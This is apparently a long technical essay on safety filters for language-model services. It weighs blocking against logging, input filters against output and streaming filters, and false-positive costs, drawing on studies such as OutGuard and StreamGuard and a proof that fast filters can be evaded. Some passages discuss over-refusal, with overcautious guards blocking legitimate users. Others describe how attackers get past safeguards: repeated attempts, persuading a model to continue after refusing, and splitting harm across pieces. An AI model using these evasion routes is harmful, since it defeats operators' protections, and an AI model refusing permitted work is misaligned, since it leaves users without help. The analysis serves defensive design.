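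Automatic bans would hurt legitimate users, though. If a guard wrongly flags 0.05% of prompts at random, about 1.4% of harmless users who send 1,000 prompts a month will get at least three flags. If 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, the operator would ban about 144 harmless users for each attacker. The ratio would be worse for biologists and security researchers, whose flags come in clusters.

The operator therefore needs someone to review the flags, which takes time. If the review finishes after the attacker has made all 20 tries, logging stops none of them, and the chance that at least one succeeds returns to 64%. With blocking, that chance stays at 5%, so blocking is most valuable when the operator is slow to respond.

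Logging also reduces privacy, because the operator has to keep people's prompts. Anthropic says it needs its 30 days of data partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, which a guard that judges each exchange separately could miss. But that reason for keeping a log applies whether or not the guard also blocks.

#### Data for retraining and forecasting

Developers can use logged prompts from failed attacks to train a better guard or to teach the main model to refuse. If the operator lets the request through, the log will also include the main model's response, which wouldn't exist if the request had been blocked.

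Failed attempts can help predict successful ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first estimates each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer. This chance is often below 1% but above zero, even when the prompt seems to fail. The paper then transforms the ten highest estimates so that their trend is roughly straight, fits a line to them, and extends the line to much larger numbers of prompts.

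Suppose the most dangerous prompt in a typical batch of 100 has a 0.1% chance of success, and the most dangerous in a typical batch of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The method would predict about a 5% chance for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the most dangerous of 100,000. In the researchers' tests of misuse, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

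A set of failed attacks can therefore give early warning if someone measures how close each one came to succeeding. The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so they don't cover attackers who adapt. They also require access to the main model, but they don't require the operator to block anything.

#### Saved computation

Blocking a prompt at the input can save the computation the main model would use to answer it, but the guard has to read every prompt. By the earlier estimates, a guard with 4 billion parameters uses about 15% as much computation as a 27-billion-parameter main model on the same text. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, blocking all the harmful prompts saves roughly 0.01% of the main model's work. The saving is even smaller if the guard and the main model run at the same time, because the main model has already started by then.

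Saved computation could matter during a flood of automated attacks. At ordinary rates of misuse, it is too small to justify a guard.

#### Insurance against a faulty update

A guard can also protect the service if a new version of the main model refuses less often than the old one. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave a harmless response to 97.84% of plainly harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6. The share of requests without a harmless response therefore nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

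For a more serious case, suppose a service gets 100 attacks a day and 5% would succeed without a guard. If a faulty update raised this to 45% for a week, 280 more attacks would succeed. A guard that blocks 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would let through only 14 of those 280. If the guard only logged attacks at first and the operator turned on blocking after one day, 52 would get through.

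So a guard on standby can provide most of the protection, as long as the operator notices the fault quickly. Anthropic measured the Mythos Preview figure as part of its standard safety tests, and an operator could also test each new version before release and use the results to decide whether to block. For some hazards, though, the 38 additional successes would be far too many.

Blocking can also work against the operator, because a distinct block message tells an attacker which safeguard stopped the request.

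### Crude requests and dual-use questions

Blocking a failing attack affects harmless users only if some of them send similar prompts. Suppose a service with a million prompts a day has a false-positive budget of 0.05%, or about 500 wrongful flags a day. On a typical day, 50 people send a crude request for help making a nerve agent, and none of them has a good reason. Another 400 send a dual-use question about testing a network's security, and 398 of them are harmless.

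Blocking the crude request uses none of the false-positive budget, while blocking the dual-use question uses about 80% of it. If the main model refuses both, all of these blocks are redundant, but only those on the dual-use question do any harm. Letting the crude request through would therefore not reduce the number of wrongful blocks.

This weakens the argument, because blocking the requests that fail most reliably often causes the fewest false positives. Larsen found that requests with obviously harmful words got slightly more consistent verdicts. Verdicts were unstable for none of the 15 self-harm requests, compared with 22% of hacking requests and 89% of copyright requests, where the boundary of harm is less clear. The analysis was exploratory, and a keyword search assigned the categories, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the main model's refusals are plausibly least dependable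 on borderline requests, which legitimate users are also most likely to send.

The argument that blocking a failing attack is a waste is strongest when the attack fails because the answer adds nothing to what the attacker already has. More tries won't change that, and harmless users may want the same answer. One example is a request to find a software flaw that every widely available model can find.

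Anthropic largely accepts the argument in this case. It says letting Fable 5 find and fix flaws that many other models could find is beneficial, although it still blocks some of this work as part of the safety margin. According to Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor allows vulnerability discovery in source code but otherwise aims to block the same risky dual-use requests as Fable 5.

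The prohibited category in Anthropic's cybersecurity policy covers work such as writing ransomware. Anthropic put most of these activities there because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do, so blocking them should use little of the false-positive budget. It will still use some, since Anthropic says defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including ways of evading security software.

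### The case for and against layers

Anthropic defends layered filtering by arguing that no single safeguard is perfect. According to its launch announcement, the aim is to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that Anthropic can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The repeated-attempts example shows why this could work, since an attacker who needs 410 tries instead of 20 is much easier to notice, and each try costs the operator no more.

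A public dispute over Fable 5 gives a better reason to keep a separate guard. After an AI researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken the model, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only persuaded it to continue despite its conversational refusals. The company called this a longstanding limitation of nearly all language models and said a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the claim. But if people can persuade a model to continue after it refuses, an operator shouldn't treat an attack as harmless just because the model has refused it so far.

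Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second safeguard, even one that overlaps with the first, reduces successful attacks whenever it stops anything that the first lets through. If 5% of attacks get past the main model and the guard misses four-fifths of those, adding the guard lowers the success rate from 5% to 4%. This shows that the guard has some value, but not that a reduction of one percentage point justifies the wrongful blocks.

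The best argument against input filters is that they have to decide too early. Li and Zhan (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, argue that a guard given only the prompt has to treat any ambiguous request as harmful, and they call this the root cause of excessive blocking. The nurse's question about a lethal dose is one such ambiguous request.

Critics can also point out that some models are now good at deciding which requests to refuse. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5 reports a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. If the main model can refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, a less capable filter in front of it may mostly add mistakes. However, single requests are the easiest test, and the model's responses in longer conversations raised some concerns about excessive detail.

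Overcautious filters also create a security risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker who can't get harmful help from a guarded service may still be able to make it refuse ordinary requests. Some critics of overcautious filters want to adjust them rather than remove them. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy hoped Anthropic could tune Fable 5's safeguards over time.

Much of this disagreement arises because defenders of layering are thinking of an attacker who keeps trying, while critics are thinking of a legitimate user with an ambiguous question. The operator has to apply the same threshold to both unless it has some other way to tell them apart.

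### When the argument holds

Suppose an operator considers raising its threshold. The change would avoid F wrongful blocks and miss N more attacks. If C is the cost of a wrongful block and L the loss from a successful attack, and logging provides all the other benefits of blocking, raising the threshold is worthwhile when the share of those N attacks that would succeed is less than

F·C / (N·L).

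The table applies this to the bell-curve guard, with F at 60,600 and N at 24. The last column shows how many tests would all have to fail to support such a low success rate with 95% confidence.

| Cost of a successful attack, in wrongful blocks | Raise the threshold if fewer than this share would succeed | Failed tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 11 |
| 1 million | 0.25% | About 1,200 |
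| 100 million | 0.0025% | About 120,000 |

When a successful attack would do limited harm, a few tests are enough to justify the higher threshold. For the most dangerous weapons, even the largest realistic number of tests may not be enough, unless the answer contains nothing an attacker couldn't easily find elsewhere.

The tests also have to use the attacks that the change would let through, including reworded and repeated ones, and the operator has to rerun the tests whenever the main model changes. Someone has to read the logs quickly enough to stop a persistent attacker. The band of scores between the two thresholds has to contain many harmless prompts. If these conditions hold, the operator should log requests in that band instead of blocking them. The operator can keep blocking the crude requests above the band, since letting them through wouldn't help any legitimate user.

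## Judging the answer instead of the prompt

An output filter reads the main model's response. If the model refused, the response usually contains nothing to block, so the attacker gets the refusal, and the operator can use its false-positive budget on requests that the model was about to help with.

Xin and colleagues ran the same filters on prompts and on answers. The table repeats the results of the four Llama Guard tests described earlier and adds what the guard flagged when it was run on the answers.

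| Main model | Attacks that succeed with no guard | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 39% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 100% | 98% |

In the first test, where every attack failed, the guard correctly flagged none of the answers. With GPT-4o, it flagged more than twice as many answers as prompts.

In the GPT-4 Turbo test, however, the guard flagged none of the answers even though 6% of the attacks succeeded. With GPT-4o it flagged 85% of the answers, but the grader counted only 71% of the attacks as successes. At least about a sixth of the flagged answers were therefore harmless by the grader's standard, so an output filter can still block attacks that have already failed.

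An output filter may also block fewer harmless requests than a prompt filter, as it did on the platform with the most wrongful blocks in Unit 42's tests. It can help, too, when a request arrives in a form the guard can't read. The text-only guards that missed such requests in tests by Zhang and colleagues could still have read the main model's answers, which were ordinary text.

### Ambiguous requests

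Li and Zhan (2026) point out in *Safe Responses Matter* that an input filter has no access to the main model's response, so it blocks a risky prompt whether the model would have given instructions, a warning or a refusal.

Reading the answer resolves some of the earlier hard cases. If the novelist asks for accurate bomb-making detail and the model writes a tense scene with no usable instructions, an output filter can let the scene through. The filter doesn't help much with the nurse, because it still has no information about who asked.

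Li and Zhan's claim that an input filter must assume the worst is slightly too strong. An operator can measure how often its main model gives harmful help with each kind of request and adjust the input threshold to match. It could even train an input filter to predict whether the main model will refuse. That filter would need retraining whenever the main model changed, whereas an output filter would just classify whatever the new model wrote.

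### OutGuard

Li and Zhan's own guard, OutGuard, reads the main model's hidden states, the same internal activations that a probe reads. It works with models that accept images as well as text, and the researchers tested it on LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5.

The researchers labeled their data in an unusual way. They collected 2,694 pairs of images and text prompts, had five language models score each answer from 1 to 5, and took the majority verdict. A score of 1 meant a refusal, 2 meant a warning or general information, and 3 to 5 counted as harmful.

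| Prompt and answer | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 500 | Allow |
| Harmful prompt, refused | 578 | Allow |
| Harmful prompt, answered with a warning | 269 | Allow |
| Harmful prompt, answered harmfully | 1,347 | Block |

OutGuard learns to block only the 1,347 prompts that got a harmful answer, whereas a guard trained on the prompts alone would learn to block all 2,194 harmful ones. Some of OutGuard's blocks would still be redundant, because answers can score a 3 under the scoring instructions without meaningfully advancing the harmful goal.

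The researchers then train a separate classifier for each layer of the main model. A harmful answer contains plenty of innocent words, so the classifier learns which tokens matter. It gives the hidden state hᵢ of each token a weight aᵢ and adds up the results,

z = Σ aᵢhᵢ,

and a final step turns z into a score. The researchers keep only the layers whose classifiers do well on validation data, 18 of them for LLaVA, and block an answer if most of those classifiers vote against it.

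#### Results

Li and Zhan's most informative comparison is with LoD, an earlier guard that also reads hidden states but that they classify as judging the input. They tested LoD as published and again after retraining it on OutGuard's data and labels.

| Main model | Guard | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers blocked | Harmless XSTest prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | LoD | 0.3% | 62.5% | 88.4% |
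| LLaVA | LoD, retrained | 9.5% | 11.2% | 70.8% |
| LLaVA | OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% | 58.4% |
| Qwen | LoD | 0% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Qwen | LoD, retrained | 0.3% | 13.0% | 100% |
| Qwen | OutGuard | 1.2% | 6.3% | 63.2% |

Retraining LoD accounts for about nine-tenths of the drop in blocked safe answers, so the new data and labels seem to matter far more than OutGuard's design. An operator with an older guard might get most of the benefit by relabeling the guard's training data.

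LoD blocked 62.5% of safe answers, but "safe answers" includes refusals of harmful requests. In the full collection, 847 of the 1,347 safe answers (63%) were refusals or warnings in response to harmful prompts. If the test portion had the same mix, a guard that flagged every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would also have blocked about 63% of safe answers. Almost all of LoD's errors may therefore be redundant blocks of refusals and warnings. OutGuard's lower rate of 7.5% shows that it avoids such blocks, as its designers intended, but is weak evidence that more legitimate users get answers.

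XSTest is a better test of that, and OutGuard does badly on it. It blocked 58% of the harmless questions with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen, which is too many for a real product, though every other guard in the comparison did worse. The prompts are text only, so the researchers had to generate a matching image for each one. That may have affected the results, but the training data probably matters more. Its harmless examples were mostly ordinary questions about pictures, so OutGuard had little chance to learn that an alarming question can have an innocent answer.

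On two datasets that OutGuard wasn't trained on, it missed 2% to 3% of harmful answers but blocked 21% of safe ones with LLaVA and 26% with Qwen. Against three jailbreak methods, it missed at most 3.5% of harmful answers and blocked up to 23% of safe ones.

OutGuard needs the model's whole answer before it can judge it, because the sum above runs over every token, although Li and Zhan present it as predicting harm before the answer is finished. It saves the work of having a second language model read the answer. A decision takes about 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 3.7 seconds for ProGuard, which examines the finished output. OutGuard adds 1.4 GB to the 13.2 GB of memory that LLaVA needs.

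### A theoretical limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that no fast input filter can protect certain language models. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the main model.
- It can't read the main model's weights, although its developers can send the model prompts while training the filter.
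- Harmless prompts are varied enough that the filter can't simply memorize them.
- Time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that anyone can open, but only after a fixed amount of computation that extra machines can't speed up. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers commonly assume that both exist, but nobody has proved it.

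The proof uses the gap in computing power to construct a main model that can open such a puzzle when the filter can't. Harmful prompts for that model can then look exactly like harmless ones to the filter, so the filter's recall on those prompts can't be noticeably higher than its false-positive rate. With a false-positive budget of 0.1%, it would catch about 0.1% of the attacks. To catch half of them, it would have to block half of all harmless prompts. A related theorem covers filters that edit prompts instead of blocking them.

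#### Output filters

Ball and colleagues' second theorem is that output filters can fail too, even if they use more computation than the main model. But the proof assumes that nobody can recognize the harm just by reading the answer, which is a much stronger condition. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. They accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

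The second theorem is therefore more relevant to advice whose consequences appear months later than to plain instructions for making a weapon, which an expert could recognize.

#### What the theorems leave open

Ball and colleagues' first theorem shows only that there are some models that filters cannot protect. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates this when it reports that the results should hold for any system based on filters. The model in the proof has a special mode built to follow hidden instructions, which Ball and colleagues call stylized behavior. They cite research in which real models behaved differently depending on context, but they don't claim that those models match their construction.

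The theorem also doesn't predict how often real attacks will get through, since a filter could stop nearly everything people try and still be vulnerable in principle. The proof doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the main model, but that doesn't show such a filter would be safe.

Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts against two fairly small guards, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, in front of models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. About 34% of the prompts got past Llama Guard and 79% got past ShieldGemma. When the guards also checked the answers, 20% to 23% of the prompts passed both of Llama Guard's checks and 66% to 71% passed both of ShieldGemma's. Some of the answers that passed may have been harmless. The experiments confirm that weak guards miss many attacks, but they don't show that a cryptographic barrier is the cause, because ordinary mistakes would produce the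 same results.

A guard that is much weaker than its main model has a blind spot that better training may not remove. This practical lesson is more convincing than the broader conclusion in the title of an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). The first theorem doesn't cover a guard that reads the model's hidden states, because that guard can use the results of the model's own computation. Such guards are therefore worth developing, although OutGuard's results show that access to hidden states isn't enough by itself.

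### What it costs to wait for the answer

Letting the main model answer every attack takes very little extra computation at ordinary rates of misuse. The delay from waiting to check the full answer matters much more, because chat services normally show an answer while the model is still writing it. At 60 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes ten seconds, and the user would see nothing until it was finished and checked.

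Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, describe the choice as holding the answer back or showing text that the guard hasn't cleared. The check itself can be quick. Xin and colleagues' table gives 0.028 seconds for Llama Guard to check a prompt and its answer, and 7.2 seconds for OpenAI's o3 model acting as a guard. (Their text gives the same numbers in milliseconds, which is implausible for o3.)

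#### Stopping an answer partway

Streaming guards check the answer as it appears. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) needed only the first 18% of the tokens, on average, to perform about as well as guards that read whole answers. *SentGuard* (2026) checks answers sentence by sentence and stopped unsafe answers after 5% to 27% of the text, depending on the test set. This avoided generating between 64 and 451 tokens per answer.

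Kavumba and colleagues' guard, StreamGuard, tries to stop an answer before the harmful part arrives. For each partial answer in its training data, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each. Another guard scored the 16 completed answers, and the average became the target that StreamGuard learned to predict:

score = expected harm of the finished answer, given the prompt and the text so far.

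An opening that usually leads to harmful instructions therefore gets a high score even if it contains nothing harmful yet.

The researchers tested the largest version of the guard on 813 unsafe answers. It stopped 92.6% of them by the end of the sentence where the harm appears, stopped 2.5% later than that, and missed 4.9%. A user might therefore read the harmful sentence before the guard stops the answer. The guard also flagged 4.5% of harmless answers to XSTest-style questions.

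A guard that forecasts from the first few words of an answer has some of the same problem as an input filter. It relies on what models usually write next, so it may stop an answer that was about to turn into a refusal. Waiting longer reduces that risk but lets the user see more of the answer.

#### Recognizing harmful help

StreamGuard scored lower on answers than on prompts, even though a guard has more to read when it judges an answer. Its F1 score was 99.7 for prompts and 83.3 for answers on HarmBench, and 89.5 and 77.8 on WildGuardTest. The prompt and answer scores aren't strictly comparable, because F1 depends on how much of each set is harmful. Qwen3Guard, a related guard that reads complete answers, scored only 87.2 and 78.9 on the answers in those two sets, so streaming can explain only part of the gap.

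Judging an answer means deciding whether it helps the attacker, and researchers' methods for grading this give very different results. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight of them on the same data. One found only 26% of the successful attacks. Another found 99%, but only 29% of the cases it flagged were real successes, because it tended to count any cooperative-sounding answer as one. A guard that made this mistake would bring back many of the redundant blocks that reading the answer was meant to remove.

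#### Harm in pieces

An answer can also look harmless on its own and become harmful only when combined with the prompt or with other parts of a long exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports successful attacks of both kinds against Anthropic's separate input and output filters. These attacks also left the attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between those two results is worrying because attackers could look for methods that reduce accuracy even less.

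Testers found four attacks that got at least half-detailed answers to every target question from the old filters, after an average of 27 hours. They found one such attack against the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together, after 100 hours. But the old filters faced about three times as many attempts, so the rates were similar, at roughly 6 and 4 per million attempts. The wider set of high-risk vulnerabilities described earlier is stronger evidence for reading both together, because the difference there was larger.

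If the pieces are in separate conversations, even the exchange classifier will miss the connection, and the operator has to rely on its logs.

### When the answer is an action

An operator can withhold a harmful answer, but can't undo an agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database. The guard therefore has to check each action before the agent takes it, because reviewing the final answer may be too late.

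Checking every action uses up the false-positive budget quickly. If a guard wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks that take 200 actions. If only ten of those actions are irreversible and the guard can stop only those, it will interrupt about 1% of these tasks. It could flag suspicious actions among the rest for later review. This works only if the operator can tell which actions are irreversible, and even reading a confidential file, which changes nothing, may do permanent harm.

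Requests that sound harmless can also lead to dangerous physical actions. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) tests a detector on such requests. The detector uses the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and caught 91.4% of them, compared with 86.6% for a separate judge at the same false-positive rate. The improvement is modest, but a detector like this can raise an alarm before the action begins.

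### Combining the two checks

The next table compares four designs for a chat service, using the average lengths from Anthropic's earlier cost estimate (19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens). It assumes that 5% of attacks would succeed with no guard, and that an input filter catches 95% of attacks whether or not they would succeed. In the last design, a first-stage classifier that uses little compute flags 5% of prompts, and a stronger guard checks those prompts along with their answers.

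| Design | Tokens the guard reads per request | Delay | Redundant blocks per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter only | 19,300 | Little or none if it runs alongside the main model | About 90 |
| Output filter only | 600, or 19,900 with the prompt | A sentence at a time, or the whole answer | Few |
| Both filters | 19,900 or more | Same as output filter only | About 90 |
| Input flag, then closer reading of the answer | About 1,000, plus the first check | None for 95% of requests | Few |

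Adding an output filter doesn't prevent the input filter's redundant blocks, but it gives the operator a second chance to stop attacks that the input filter misses. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, where 98% of attacks succeeded unguarded, Llama Guard flagged 67% of the prompts and 81% of the answers, and 13% of the attacks got past both checks. If its misses on prompts and answers had been independent, only about 6% would have.

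The fourth design avoids most redundant blocks because a suspicious prompt only leads to a closer look. As in any cascade, the first threshold has to be very low, or attacks whose prompts look harmless will never be examined more closely. If the delay from a closer look is a hundredth as bad as a wrongful block, then under the cost rule, the threshold for a closer look is about a hundred times lower than for a block. Anthropic's two-stage system also keeps its probe running while the model writes, so an exchange can trigger the closer look partway through the answer.

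For most ambiguous requests, this fourth design looks best. An operator might still block crude requests for weapons at the input, since even one leaked sentence could matter.
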